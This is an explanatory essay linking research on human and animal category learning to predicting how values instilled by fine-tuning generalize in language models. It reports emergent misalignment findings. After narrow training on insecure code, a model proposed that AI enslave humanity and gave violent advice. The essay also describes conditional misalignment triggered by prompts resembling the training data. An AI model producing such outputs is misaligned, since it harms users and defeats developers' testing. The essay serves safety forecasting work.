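# Using Research on Human Category Learning to Predict How Fine-Tuned Values Generalize

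## The prediction problem and what psychology offers

Fine-tuning means training an existing language model further on a smaller, chosen set of examples. Developers use it to give a model traits, which are describable patterns of behaviour such as honesty, sycophancy or a habit of giving unsafe advice. A trait that guides the model's choices is a value. The examples cover only a small part of the situations the model will later meet, so developers need to know how the trait will generalize, meaning what the model will do in situations unlike the examples. Psychologists have studied the same problem in people and animals for decades, largely through experiments on how learners sort things into categories. Their findings suggest a procedure for predicting how a fine-tuned value will generalize. No published work carries out the whole procedure. Its steps come from separate results in psychology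 and machine learning, and some have much stronger evidence than others.

### Same training, different lessons

In 1961 the psychologist George Reynolds trained two pigeons to peck at a lit key. When the key showed a white triangle on a red background, pecking brought food at irregular intervals averaging three minutes. When it showed a white circle on a green background, pecking brought nothing. After six sessions Reynolds withheld the food and showed the birds each figure on a black background and each colour without a figure. Neither bird pecked much at the circle or at green. One pecked mainly at the triangle, and the other pecked mainly at red.

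Red and the triangle had always appeared together, so a bird that attended to only one of them lost no food. Vila and Monroy (2015), in *La atención en el pichón después de 50 años*, describe the experiment in detail and note that Reynolds gave no experimental reason for the difference between the two birds.

The original study used only two birds, and the later pigeon studies that Vila and Monroy review disagree with it. Farthing and Hearst reported in 1970 that pigeons were more sensitive to the colour than to the shape. Wilkie and Mason used a more thorough test in 1976. After training birds on shape and colour together, they measured how fast the birds then learned about each part alone, and concluded that both parts could control the pecking. A bird that ignores the triangle in a simple test may therefore still have learned something about it. Likewise, a trait that a language model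 doesn't show on one set of test questions can appear on another.

Castro, Albrecht-Buehler and Wasserman (2026) repeat the main point with better measurements in *Focused and distributed*. They taught six pigeons to sort pictures of five coloured circles into two categories. One circle always indicated the right category. Of the other four, three indicated the right category and one the wrong one, so a bird could succeed by watching the reliable circle or by combining several of the others. All six birds reached 90% accuracy, in 5 to 36 days.

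The experimenters then showed pictures in which the reliable circle indicated one category and most of the other circles indicated the other. One bird followed the reliable circle on 94% of these trials and another on only 36%, so the group average of 76% describes neither. The experimenters also used the birds' choices to estimate attention weights, which measure how much differences along one dimension count when the learner judges similarity. One pigeon put all its weight on the reliable circle, while four others divided theirs among several circles, some almost evenly. The colours and positions of the circles varied between pairs of birds, which may explain some of these differences, but accuracy in training clearly did not show what each bird had learned.

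People seem to vary less than pigeons on this kind of task. In an earlier comparison of the two species, *Selective and distributed attention in human and pigeon category learning*, Castro, Savic and colleagues found that most human adults put all their attention on the fully reliable feature, while pigeons tended to spread theirs.

### Why the examples do not settle the matter

The general problem is called underdetermination. A dimension is a way in which situations can differ, such as colour or shape for a pigeon, or topic, kind of task, type of user or degree of harm for a language model. When two dimensions vary together throughout the training examples, a learner can use either without making mistakes. More examples of the same kind do not help, because they fit both dimensions equally well. Only an example that separates the two, such as a triangle on green, gives any information about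 which should count.

The difficulty is more general than a pair of badly arranged cues. The philosopher Nelson Goodman argued in 1972 that similarity is too loose a notion to explain anything, because any two things are alike in endless respects. Wu, Meder and Schulz (2025), in *Unifying Principles of Generalization*, count this among the famous criticisms of similarity-based theories and describe the modern reply, which is that a good theory has to explain how people construct a measure of similarity that suits the context. On this view, the examples alone can't explain how people generalize, and the explanation must also include something about the learner.

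Generalization can be predictable even when training underdetermines it. Vila and Monroy adapted Reynolds's design for four psychology students, who had 30 seconds to escape from a collapsing Maya temple on a computer screen. The hidden exit lay in the right-angled corner of a triangle, next to a purple glyph. When the experimenters tested the two cues separately, all four students relied more on the glyph than on the geometry. In a second experiment, they varied the colour of the glyph, and the geometry had more influence. The samples are tiny, but the students agreed with one another and changing one cue reversed the outcome, which suggests that the choice between equally valid cues depends on things an observer can find out in advance.

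Artificial neural networks face the same ambiguity. A network trained on photographs might recognize cows by the green background they usually stand against, an example from Thalmann and Schulz's (2025) review of human and machine generalization. It would do well on ordinary test photographs but fail to recognize a cow on a beach.

### How fine-tuning teaches a trait

Developers fine-tune language models in three main ways. In supervised fine-tuning, they collect prompts with the answers they want, and training raises the probability of each word in those answers. Training on preference pairs uses two answers to the same prompt, one marked as better, and makes that answer more likely relative to the other. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers. A person, another model or an automatic check scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

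None of these methods specifies which property of an answer matters. Suppose a developer wants an honest model and fine-tunes it on medical questions, each with an answer that admits uncertainty. The answers fit honesty about the limits of one's knowledge, but they fit caution about health or deference to doctors equally well. Preference pairs rule out some explanations, because a property both answers share cannot explain why one is better. But if the better answer is usually longer, length could still be the reason. In reinforcement learning, the score is ambiguous in the same way, since a reward for code that passes its tests fits both good programming and any trick that gets the code to pass. Even examples about something as trivial as a preference among cheeses can fit either a taste in food or some wider value behind it.

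In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues first reported the best-known case of narrow training changing a model's behaviour broadly. They fine-tuned GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's main models, to write code with security holes, which it did more than 80% of the time after fine-tuning and rarely before. The team then tested it on selected questions unrelated to programming. About 20% of its answers were misaligned, against 0% for the original model, according to *人工知能:整合性のとれていない大規模言語モデルはタスク間で悪影響を広げる可能性がある*, Nature Asia's notice of the version that *Nature* published in January 2026. Its answers to a request for philosophical reflections included a proposal that artificial intelligence should enslave humanity, and its answers to other questions sometimes contained harmful or violent advice. The team used the term emergent misalignment for broad harmful behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on a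 narrow kind of bad example, and found it in several models, including one from Alibaba's Qwen family.

Like the pigeons' triangle on red, the insecure code examples fitted more than one lesson. They were consistent with a narrow habit, writing poor code, and a much broader one, harming the person who asks. GPT-4o picked up a good deal of the broader habit. It nearly always did what the examples showed, and it misbehaved in about one in five answers on entirely different subjects. These two percentages give a rough indication of how far the training generalised, but they measure different behaviours and can't be compared directly.

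Safety training can also fail to spread, as when a model that has learned to refuse a harmful request in English complies with the same request in another language. A developer therefore has to consider that fine-tuning may generalize either too broadly or too narrowly.

### What a forecast has to state

A useful forecast, made before anyone tests the fine-tuned model, specifies the dimensions along which the behaviour will carry over. In the medical example, researchers might predict that admissions of uncertainty will spread to other topics, such as law and finance, but not to other kinds of task, such as fiction or translation. The forecast "the model will become more honest" is too vague to be useful because almost any later observation would fit it.

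A prediction also has to specify how quickly the behaviour weakens along each dimension. Psychologists draw this as a generalization gradient, a curve showing how a learned response falls off as new inputs differ more from the training examples. *Chapter 7* of a University of Louisiana course text on learning explains that a wide curve means the learner responds to many stimuli besides the trained one, while a steep curve means it responds strongly to some and weakly to others. The same model can have a wide gradient along one dimension and a steep one along another, so a single overall score is a poor summary. In the medical example, a developer might predict that the model will admit uncertainty in 90% of its answers about medicine, 60% about law and 10% about cookery. These figures are invented, but a real forecast needs numbers like these for a test to prove it wrong.

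The remaining part is the context in which the behaviour appears. Reynolds showed why context should be considered separately in a second experiment, where he added a lamp beside the key. The triangle brought food when the lamp was green, and the red background brought food when it was yellow. Background colour then controlled the birds' pecking only under the yellow lamp, and the effect depended on the lamp's brightness. For a language model, the equivalent of the lamp might be an instruction at the start of the conversation, a required output format or a phrase that recurs in the training data. In what researchers call conditional misalignment, a model behaves well on ordinary questions but badly when the prompt resembles its fine-tuning examples. Someone who tested the model without the right cue would conclude that the bad behaviour had not spread.

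Some evidence suggests that forecasts this detailed are possible. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that the misalignment is broad but uneven, with some evaluation questions drawing much worse answers than others. They could predict fine-grained alignment scores after the narrow fine-tuning using the model's activations, the numbers a neural network computes internally while it processes an input. These activations were recorded before the fine-tuning, while the model processed only the evaluation questions. So where the misbehaviour appears depends partly on what is already in the model before fine-tuning.

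The same team tried to steer one narrow fine-tuning towards a different solution by changing the learning schedule, but found no strong run that fitted the training examples equally well and remained better aligned elsewhere. The pigeons, by contrast, reached the same accuracy in quite different ways. The team's result comes from a single fine-tuning task. If it held more widely, language models would be easier to predict than pigeons, because two training runs on the same data would tend to reach the same solution.

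### The research on people

Most of the human evidence comes from one kind of experiment. Participants learn to sort unfamiliar objects, such as drawings of faces from two invented families, and receive feedback until they make few mistakes. In a transfer test, they then classify objects they have not seen before, and the pattern of their answers shows what they learned. Taylor, Cortese and colleagues (2021), in *How do we generalize?*, give an everyday equivalent: someone bitten by a stranger's German Shepherd becomes nervous around other German Shepherds and other large dogs, but stays comfortable with the neighbour's chihuahua. This person generalizes by size or breed, but might have generalized by whether the dog belonged to a stranger. Wu and colleagues describe a long dispute over whether people make such judgements by explicit rules or by similarity to earlier cases. Most current theories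 combine the two. Thalmann and Schulz distinguish in-domain generalization, to new cases of a familiar kind, from out-of-domain generalization, to cases of a kind the learner has not met. This distinction also matters for language models. People do well at much of this, but not all of it. Practice on a working-memory task, for instance, can bring large gains on that task and none on very similar ones.

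Few papers on artificial intelligence use this research explicitly. *Distinguishing rule- and exemplar-based generalization in learning systems*, published by Ishita Dasgupta, Erin Grant and Thomas Griffiths in 2022, does. It applies the psychologists' distinction between following a rule and comparing with stored examples to neural networks. According to Thalmann and Schulz, the networks leaned towards similarity but also used rules. Most work on fine-tuned language models keeps to the vocabulary of machine learning. Zhang and colleagues, for example, look for the causes of emergent misalignment in training dynamics, the data and "model priors", the tendencies a model has before fine-tuning. Model priors have a close counterpart in a 1992 psychological proposal, cited by Thalmann and Schulz, that people attend to the dimensions they expect to matter, given what they already know, and ignore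 the rest.

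## Choosing a measure of similarity

To draw a generalization gradient, researchers first have to choose a measure of similarity between new inputs and the training examples. Psychologists faced this problem with much simpler material, such as coloured lights and musical notes. They found that physical measurements often gave the wrong answer, and that inferring similarity from the learner's own behaviour worked better.

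### From wavelength to psychological distance

In 1956 Norman Guttman and Harry Kalish published some of the first generalization gradients for pigeons. They rewarded birds for pecking at a key lit in one colour, such as a yellowish green with a wavelength of 550 nanometres, and then showed them other colours without giving food. The birds pecked most at the training colour and less at colours further from it in either direction.

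Wavelength is a reasonable measure of similarity between colours over a short stretch of the spectrum, but not over the whole. Red and violet lie at opposite ends, yet most people find them more alike than red and green. Similarly, a note can sound more like the note an octave above it than like a note in between. Physical units also make it hard to compare gradients, because nobody can say how many nanometres of wavelength equal one semitone of pitch.

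The American psychologist Roger Shepard got round this by inferring similarity from people's mistakes. Suppose a person learns a different response for each of ten colours and sometimes gives one colour's response to another. Shepard's method places the colours as points in a space, with pairs closer together the more often they are confused. This technique is called multidimensional scaling, and the result is called a psychological space. *Universal law of generalization (1)* (2024), a set of reading notes on Shepard's work, points out that the technique assumes only that responses become less likely as distance grows, so the shape of the curve is an empirical finding.

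In 1987 Shepard reported that the curve had nearly the same shape across many experiments on people and animals, and proposed it as a universal law. The probability g that a learner extends a response to a new stimulus falls roughly exponentially with its distance d from the trained one:

g(d) = e^(−kd)

Here e is about 2.718 and k sets how steep the gradient is. Each equal step away reduces the response by the same proportion. If the response drops to 50% after one step, it drops to 25% after two and 12.5% after three.

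### Why the curve might be exponential

Shepard also proposed an explanation for the shape, which he and Sheila Kannappan summarize in a paper on neural networks, *Connectionist Implementation of a Theory of Generalization*. An animal eats an unfamiliar berry and falls ill. The berry belongs to a natural kind whose members are all poisonous, and that kind occupies a region of the animal's psychological space. Shepard called this a consequential region. The animal knows that the region includes the berry it ate, but not how large the region is or where its edges lie. According to Shepard and Kannappan, the best it can do is to consider every region that includes the first berry and work out the probability that the consequential region also includes the next one.

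The calculation is short when there is only one dimension. Take a region of width s that includes the first berry, and a second berry at distance d. If s is larger than d, the chance that the region includes both is (s − d)/s. If s is smaller, the chance is zero. Wide regions are also more likely to include the first berry at all, so each width counts in proportion to s. Multiplying the two leaves s − d, and averaging over all possible widths gives

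g(d) = average of (s − d), counting negative values as zero, divided by the average of s

The value of g(d) depends on which widths the animal expects. If it knows only the average width, m, the assumption that adds the least further information is that widths follow an exponential distribution. The formula then becomes g(d) = e^(−d/m), which is Shepard's law with k equal to 1/m. The gradient is therefore less steep for a learner that expects broader kinds. Shepard and Kannappan add that other reasonable assumptions about width also give a curve close to an exponential.

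This makes generalization a sensible inference about what belongs together, not just a failure to notice differences. An animal may see that the second berry is darker and still avoid it.

### Combining several dimensions

Most new situations differ from the training examples in more than one way. If two stimuli differ by a along one dimension and by b along another, Shepard's formula for the total distance is

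d = (|a|^r + |b|^r)^(1/r)

The two important cases are r = 1 and r = 2. With r = 1, the formula adds the differences to give city-block distance, which is how far someone would walk along a grid of streets. With r = 2, it gives straight-line, or Euclidean, distance. For differences of 3 and 4, the city-block distance is 7 and the Euclidean distance is 5.

City-block distance fits dimensions that people can easily consider separately, such as a shape's size and orientation, while Euclidean distance fits dimensions that blend together in perception, such as a colour's lightness and saturation. Shepard also used consequential regions to explain this difference. Averaging over regions gives roughly city-block distance if a kind's extents along the two dimensions are independent, and something closer to Euclidean distance if they tend to increase together.

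The choice can change a forecast noticeably. In the medical example, suppose the habit of admitting uncertainty keeps 70% of its strength when only the topic changes and 50% when only the kind of task changes. If both change, the exponential law predicts 35% (70% of 50%) with city-block distance and about 46% with Euclidean distance. These figures are invented, but a developer could run the same comparison on a real model by testing each change alone and then both together.

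### Objections to the law

The best-known contrary evidence came from the psychologist Robert Nosofsky, who studied how people identify and classify stimuli that vary along several dimensions. His data fitted a Gaussian curve, in which similarity depends on the square of the distance. The curve is nearly flat close to the training stimulus and then drops quickly. In *Discrimination and Generalization in Identification and Classification*, Shepard (1986) accepted that the results appeared to contradict both the exponential curve and the use of city-block distance for separable dimensions.

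Shepard replied that Nosofsky's stimuli were very hard to tell apart. Mistaking one stimulus for another is a perceptual error, whereas the law concerns cases in which the learner sees a difference but responds in the same way. Daniel Ennis then turned this reply into a mathematical model in which the same stimulus is represented at a slightly different point in psychological space each time a person sees it. Similarity between points is exponential, but when stimuli are easily confused, this random variation makes the curve look Gaussian. Nosofsky (1988), in *On Exemplar-Based Exemplar Representations*, called the proposal highly promising but noted that its quantitative accuracy remained to be tested.

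The reply is plausible, but it limits the law to stimuli the learner can clearly distinguish, and the extra scatter makes the theory harder to refute. The restriction may not matter much for language models, since a medical question and a legal one are easy to tell apart.

Amos Tversky raised a deeper problem in 1977. The distance from A to B always equals the distance from B to A, but human judgements of similarity often depend on which item is compared to which. Tversky found that people rated North Korea as more similar to China than China to North Korea. No arrangement of points can reproduce this unless the theory adds something else, such as a bias towards better-known items.

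Another objection, that the law is circular, is only partly fair. Shepard did take the distances from the same kind of responses they are supposed to explain. But a single arrangement of points has to fit every pair of stimuli at once, which random data would rarely allow, and nothing in the method forces the curve to be exponential. The law has also held up in honeybees, which are very unlike the animals Shepard considered. In 2000 Ken Cheng trained bees to find sugar water at one location and found exponential gradients when he moved the container.

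The law's curve is better established than its explanation. In 2018 Chris Sims derived the curve from the idea that perception uses limited capacity efficiently, and Steven Frank derived it from general requirements on measurement scales. An exponential gradient therefore does not show that a learner reasons about consequential regions.

None of these disputes affects Shepard's choice to measure distance in the learner's terms. *Perceptual-cognitive universals as reflections of the world* (Shepard, 2001) compares this choice to Einstein's physics, in which the laws take the same form for every observer only under the right description of space and time. For a fine-tuned model, the corresponding advice is to measure the similarity between two situations in the model's terms rather than the developer's.

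The learner's space can also change during training. Shepard and Kannappan simulated a small network with 20 inputs arranged along a line. They taught it ten responses in turn, each tied to the same five neighbouring inputs, and allowed its internal connections to change. When they taught it a new response to one of the five, the response spread less to inputs outside that group than it would have in an untrained network. The space changed much more slowly than the responses did. If large models behave similarly, a measurement taken before a short fine-tuning run should still be useful afterwards, but this tiny network is weak evidence for that.

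### Learning values through human-like similarity

In *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*, Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2024) made an early attempt to connect similarity with the learning of values. They asked the slightly different question of whether a machine learns human values better if it judges similarity as people do. In their example, a household robot receives a penalty for stealing candy. Its owner wants it to avoid other kinds of theft too, without having to try each one. Whether it does depends on which actions it treats as similar to stealing candy.

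The team wrote 50 short descriptions of morally relevant actions. People judged how similar the actions were to one another and rated each on ten scales, including morality, honesty, fairness and loyalty. Various language models also judged how similar the actions were. The researchers gave each model's table of similarities to a simple learning program, which estimated the value of an action from the values of similar actions it had already tried. The program was trained on 25 actions for 1,000 rounds and then chose among the other 25 without further feedback.

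Programs with more human-like similarities generally chose better. For morality, the rank correlation between human-likeness and the average score on new actions was 0.63. A rank correlation measures how well two orderings agree, where −1 means opposite orders, 0 means no relation, and 1 means identical orders. The correlation was positive for nine of the ten scales, the lowest of these being enjoyability at 0.23. The exception was the difficulty of an action, which the team suspects varies too much between people to be part of any shared human representation.

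For forecasting, the more useful result is that similarities between practised and new actions mattered more than similarities among practised actions. Wynn and colleagues had predicted mathematically that mistakes about the first kind would do more harm. For morality, the correlation rose to 0.77 when they counted only the first kind and was 0.50 when they counted only the second. A developer should therefore concentrate on measuring how close the fine-tuning examples are to the situations that matter after release.

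A control experiment showed that human-like similarity works best only for some rewards. When the reward was the length of the description, a program that measured similarity by length scored 80 on average during practice, against 70 for one that used human judgements. When the reward was morality, the length-based program scored 44, against 80 for the one that used human judgements.

Wynn and colleagues kept each program's similarities fixed, whereas fine-tuning can alter a language model's internal representations. When they had nine language models play the same game directly in text, the correlation with average reward shrank to 0.1. Most of the models chose almost no immoral actions, so there was little variation to explain. The study gives good reason to think similarity governs how values generalize in simple learners, but only weak evidence about chatbots. It also does not show where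 a particular model will generalize if its similarities differ from ours.

### Comparing values inside a model

Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) address the forecasting problem much more directly in *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*. They fine-tuned models on one value at a time, measured the effects on dozens of others, and asked which measure of similarity could have predicted those effects.

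Their 66 values come from the constitution Anthropic wrote to describe how its Claude models should behave. They include giving honest feedback on creative work, keeping quiet about political opinions and avoiding unnecessary padding. The team used four base models, which had learned to predict text but had not yet been trained as assistants. Two were Olmo 3 models, with 7 and 32 billion parameters, and two were Qwen 3 models, with 8 and 30 billion. For each value, they fine-tuned separate copies of the models using either supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on 5,000 example conversations or direct preference optimization (DPO) on 4,000 preference pairs. Only 49 values had enough pairs for DPO, so the comparisons cover training on those 49 and testing on all 66.

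To test a value, the researchers used situations in which it conflicts with another one and the model has to favour one of the two. Across more than 11,000 such situations, another language model scored how well each response fitted the value under test. Averaging these scores gives a number between 0 and 1. If that number is a before fine-tuning and a′ afterwards, the generalization score G is

G = (a′ − a)/(1 − a) if the score rises

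G = (a′ − a)/a if the score falls

G is the change in a score divided by the largest change possible in that direction. Suppose a model scores 0.60 for honest feedback, and fine-tuning it to avoid padding raises this to 0.70. The score has risen by 0.10 out of a possible 0.40, so G is 0.25. If the same training had lowered the score to 0.45, it would have fallen by 0.15 out of a possible 0.60, and G would be −0.25. The simple difference a′ − a ranks the pairs of values almost identically, with a correlation of 0.97, so the choice of formula matters little.

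For the 8-billion-parameter Qwen model trained with DPO, G averaged 0.33 for the value the team was training and had an average magnitude of 0.18 for other values. Some of the 0.18 is random variation, but a developer who looked only at the intended value would miss substantial side effects.

Liu and colleagues then compared five ways of representing a value as a list of numbers. All but the description method start from responses that a base model wrote when instructed to support or oppose the value.

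| Representation | How the team computed it |
|---|---|
| Description | A standard text-comparison model converts the value's written definition into numbers |
| Behaviour | The same text-comparison model converts supporting and opposing responses into numbers, and the team takes the average difference |
| Weights | One copy of the model trains on supporting responses and another on opposing ones, and the team subtracts one set of weights from the other |
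| Persona vector | The average activations for opposing responses, subtracted from those for supporting responses |
| Gradient | The average direction in which DPO would initially push the model's activations |

For each pair of values, they computed the cosine similarity of the two lists, which measures how closely the lists point in the same direction. It is 1 for the same direction, 0 for perpendicular directions and −1 for opposite ones. A good representation should give high similarity to pairs with high G.

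Comparing written definitions of the values with a text-comparison model was almost useless, with a rank correlation of 0.05, while the best methods based on activations reached 0.45. The same text-comparison model did much better when it compared example responses instead of definitions, though still significantly worse than the activation-based methods. The improvement therefore comes partly from using behaviour and partly from using the model's activations.

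Two values from the list, declining to enable self-destructive patterns and helping users with legal but risky choices, help explain why descriptions failed. Their definitions are about similar subjects, but the values can call for opposite answers to the same person. A text-comparison model may rate them as similar because of the shared subject, despite the conflict. A thoughtful human reader would probably notice the conflict, so the correlation of 0.05 for automatic text comparison does not show how well people would predict G.

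### How much remains unexplained

A correlation of 0.45 is modest. Its square is about 0.20, so the best methods account for about a fifth of the variation in how the pairs rank. They can help a developer decide which side effects to test first, but they can't replace the tests.

Cosine similarity is the same in both directions, so it cannot predict generalization perfectly if generalization has the kind of asymmetry Tversky identified in people. For example, training a model to admit the limits of its knowledge might make its feedback on creative work more honest, even if training it to give honest feedback did little to make it admit those limits. A symmetric measure would give both cases the same score. Liu and colleagues estimated the resulting limit by averaging the two directions for each pair and correlating the averages with the original scores, which gave 0.89. A symmetric measure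 could therefore explain at most about 79% of the variance, and the best methods explain about a quarter of that. Some of the asymmetry may also be noise in the scores, which no measure could predict.

These results test a weaker claim than Shepard's law. A rank correlation measures only whether closer values tend to receive more transfer, so it would be the same whether transfer fell with distance along an exponential curve, a Gaussian curve or a straight line. The results support measuring similarity inside the learner, but they leave open the shape of the generalization gradient in language models.

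The same internal similarities also helped predict how well a model would keep to its values after a response that violated them. The team fine-tuned the smaller Qwen model on 64 different sets of six values, inserted such a response into the conversation, and checked whether the model still followed the values. Models trained on sets of values with more similar persona vectors did so better, with a correlation of 0.43. The similarity of the written descriptions had no significant relation to how well the models followed their values.

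A more direct way to predict G may be to measure it on another model. The full tables of generalization scores for different base models correlated at 0.87 to 0.94 when the training method was the same. For example, the 7-billion-parameter Olmo model matched the 32-billion one at 0.93 under DPO. Fine-tuning a small model first could therefore give a much better forecast than any of the five representations, though it requires running the training. Some of this agreement may come from values that almost any fine-tuning would shift in the same direction, but that regularity is also useful for forecasting.

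Agreement across training methods was lower, between 0.58 and 0.69, even for the same base model. The DPO and SFT runs used different data, so the experiment can't show whether the method or the data lowered it. A trial on a small model should therefore use the same method and data as the planned run.

### Predicting individual questions

A developer may need to know which particular requests will get a bad answer, as well as which values will change. Zhang and colleagues studied this in their work on emergent misalignment, where harmfulness can vary widely between requests. After they fine-tuned a Qwen coding model on insecure code, its average harmlessness score for the remark "I feel bored" was 83 out of 100. When the answer had to be in JSON, a structured data format, the score was almost 100.

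They measured how strongly each question's activations before fine-tuning pointed along 150 randomly chosen directions. They then used a statistical model to predict from those measurements how harmless the answers would be after fine-tuning. The model explained between 22% and 52% of the variation in harmlessness between questions, depending on the training data, the test questions and the way of summarizing the activations. When they shuffled the scores at random, the model could no longer predict them.

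The statistical model learned from the fine-tuned model's scores on some questions and then predicted its scores on others, so someone had to fine-tune the model and test it on part of the set first. The predictions were still typically off by 16 to 21 points on the 100-point scale, compared with 24 to 27 for guessing the average. This method could help a developer extend a limited set of tests to many more questions, but many individual predictions would be inaccurate.

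Another part of the study is closer to Shepard's idea and needs no scores from the fine-tuned model. The team measured how much the activations for each test question overlapped with those for the training questions, again before fine-tuning. Questions with more overlap later shifted more similarly to the training questions. Using activations from the middle layer at the last word or symbol of the question, a curve based on overlap explained 84% of the variation in how similar the shifts were, compared with about 3% for overlap with random directions.

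Here too, the result depends heavily on how one measures similarity. The 84% figure fell to 26% at the final layer, and to 25% at the middle layer when the researchers averaged over all the words in the question. They tested only three combinations of model, training data and questions, all with models from one family. The 84% also refers to changes in activations, which only indirectly indicate whether an answer will be harmful.

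The statistical model that predicted harmlessness had one advantage over cosine similarity, because it could weight each of its 150 directions differently and drop those that did not help. Cosine similarity has no adjustable weights, so it lacks a counterpart to psychologists' attention weights.

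## Estimating how much each dimension counts

Some dimensions matter much more to a learner than others, so predicting how far a trait will spread requires knowing each dimension's importance as well as the distance along it. Colour mattered a great deal to one of Reynolds's pigeons and little to the other. Psychologists express this importance with attention weights, and the standard way of estimating them comes from Robert Nosofsky's 1986 generalized context model.

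### The generalized context model

The model assumes that a learner remembers every training example and its category. Psychologists call a remembered example an exemplar. To classify a new case, the learner compares it with every exemplar.

The calculation starts with the distance between the new case, x, and one exemplar, y:

d(x, y) = (w₁|x₁ − y₁|^r + w₂|x₂ − y₂|^r + …)^(1/r)

This is Shepard's formula for combining dimensions with an attention weight, w, in front of each difference. The weights cannot be negative, and they add up to 1. Shepard's exponential law then turns the distance into a similarity:

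s(x, y) = e^(−c × d(x, y))

Here c is the learner's sensitivity, the equivalent of k in Shepard's law. Next, the model adds up the similarities between the new case and every exemplar in a category. For category A, this gives

S_A(x) = sum of s(x, y) over all exemplars y in A

The last step is a choice rule, which gives the probability that the learner puts the new case in category A rather than category B:

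P(A) = S_A(x) / (S_A(x) + S_B(x))

Researchers estimate the weights from a learner's answers. In *Successful generalization of conceptual knowledge after training to remember specific events*, Houser, Resnick and Zeithamova (2024) did this with cartoon animals that varied in eight features, such as colour and tail shape. Each participant classified animals in a 68-trial test without feedback. A computer then searched for the sensitivity and the eight weights that made that person's answers most probable. Each extra dimension adds a weight to estimate, so a developer who wants to track many dimensions needs many more test questions.

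Changing the weights stretches or shrinks the psychological space along each dimension. Suppose a learner starts with weights of 0.5 on each of two dimensions and moves to 0.8 and 0.2. With city-block distance, differences along the first dimension now count 60% more, and differences along the second count 60% less. If a dimension's weight is zero, the learner treats cases that differ only on that dimension as identical.

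### A worked example

Consider again the model that a developer fine-tuned to admit uncertainty when it answers medical questions. Suppose that only two dimensions matter, the task and the topic, and that any change of task or topic counts as a distance of 1. Suppose also that the sensitivity is 2 and that the weights are 0.8 for task and 0.2 for topic. All these numbers are invented. With city-block distance, and treating the whole training set as one exemplar, the model gives these similarities:

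| New situation | Weighted distance | Similarity to training |
|---|---|---|
| Legal questions (new topic) | 0.2 | e^(−0.4) = 0.67 |
| Medical fiction (new task) | 0.8 | e^(−1.6) = 0.20 |
| Legal fiction (both new) | 1.0 | e^(−2) = 0.14 |

With equal weights, the similarity would be 0.37 for either change alone and still 0.14 for both together. Moving attention between the two dimensions therefore changes the direction in which the habit spreads most easily, but the similarity when both change depends only on the sensitivity.

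Under the choice rule, how often the model admits uncertainty depends on both the similarity and the strength of the competing behaviour, here the model's old habit of answering confidently. A similarity of 0.67 therefore does not mean that the model will admit uncertainty in 67% of its answers. If the old habit has a strength of 0.2 in every situation, another invented figure, the model admits uncertainty in 83% of answers like those in training, 77% when the topic changes, 50% when the task changes and 40% when both do. If the old habit is five times as strong, the percentages fall to 50%, 40%, 17% and 12% respectively.

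A developer can also work backwards from observed behaviour to estimate the weights. The odds of a behaviour are the probability that it occurs divided by the probability that it does not. If the competing behaviour is equally strong everywhere, dividing the odds in a new situation by the odds in training gives the similarity between the two. Two tests, one that changes only the topic and one that changes only the task, are then enough to estimate the two weights and the sensitivity. A third test that changes both topic and task can show whether the model predicts accurately.

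### Do fitted weights mean anything?

A model with adjustable weights can fit many patterns of answers, so a good fit is weak evidence. The fit is more convincing if the weights change sensibly when the learner gets a different task with the same material. In *Further tests of an exemplar-similarity approach to relating identification and categorization*, Nosofsky placed 16 stimuli in a psychological space using people's errors in telling them apart. He then used that space to predict how people would categorize the same stimuli in four tasks. The predictions were accurate, but only because he let the attention weights change between tasks.

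Broschard, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *Selective attention in rat visual category learning*, found a similar pattern in rats. The animals sorted discs of black and white stripes that varied in width and angle. In the training task, 24 rats needed only one of these dimensions and 23 others needed both. After training, the team showed the rats a wider range of discs and fitted the generalized context model to each animal's choices. On average, the model accounted for about 89% of the variation (mean R squared of 0.889). Rats that needed one dimension gave it more weight than the other, and rats that needed both weighted them about equally.

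The rats did not use their attention as efficiently as they could have. In a separate analysis of where each rat drew the line between categories, only 10 of the 24 animals in the one-dimension task relied on that dimension alone. The model's fit is also weaker evidence of how well it predicts choices than of how well it describes them, because the researchers estimated the weights from the same choices they used to test the fit.

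### Learning the weights from mistakes

The generalized context model uses attention weights but does not explain how a learner arrives at them. The psychologist John Kruschke, in *ALCOVE*, added a learning process, and published a fuller account in 1992. ALCOVE is a small neural network with one input for each dimension and one internal unit for each exemplar. When the network receives a stimulus x, the unit for exemplar j becomes active according to its similarity:

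a_j = e^(−c(α₁|h_j1 − x₁| + α₂|h_j2 − x₂| + …))

Here h_j1 is the exemplar's position on dimension 1, and α₁ is the attention to that dimension. Each exemplar unit has a connection of strength v_kj to each category k, and the category's output, o_k, is the sum of v_kj × a_j over all exemplars. Unlike the similarities in Nosofsky's model, these connections can be negative, so an exemplar can count as evidence against a category. A choice rule then turns the outputs into probabilities.

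After each answer, ALCOVE compares the outputs with the correct ones, t_k, and adjusts both the connections and the attention in whatever direction reduces the squared error. Fine-tuning adjusts the weights of a language model by the same general method, called gradient descent. For attention to dimension i, calculus gives

change in α_i = −λ × sum over j and k of (t_k − o_k) × v_kj × a_j × c × |h_ji − x_i|

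where λ is a learning rate. If an exemplar pushes the network towards the wrong category, attention increases on the dimensions where that exemplar differs from the current stimulus, which makes the two less similar. If it pushes towards the right category, attention to those dimensions decreases.

If all the training examples have the same value on a dimension, the last term of the formula, |h_ji − x_i|, is always zero, so attention to that dimension never changes. A network trained only on medical examples would keep whatever attention to topic it had at the start, and how far a trait spread to other topics would depend on that starting value.

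The same reasoning applies to Reynolds's experiment, where red always appeared with the triangle. If ALCOVE began with equal attention to colour and shape, and the stimuli differed equally on both, the formula would always change attention to both by the same amount. A strong preference for one would have to come from unequal starting attention or unequal differences between the stimuli. Equal starting attention is also a doubtful assumption for neural networks, which often rely more on some features than on others that predict equally well.

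ALCOVE can stretch its space only along the dimensions it starts with, not diagonally along a mixture of two, such as size and angle. Kruschke considered this realistic because people usually take longer to learn categories separated by a diagonal line. Nobody knows in advance whether a language model's space stretches along "task" and "topic". If the model's own dimensions mix the two, separate weights for task and topic will describe its behaviour poorly.

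The weights also depend on how long training lasts. Kruschke trained ALCOVE on simulated categories in which most examples followed a simple rule but two exceptions appeared four times as often as the other examples. The model learned the exceptions better at first. Once it had built up connections between exemplars and categories, it shifted attention away from the irrelevant dimension and did better on the examples that followed the rule. The simulation used no human data, but it gives a reason to expect that a brief fine-tuning run and a long one on the same examples may generalize differently.

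### Six ways to divide eight objects

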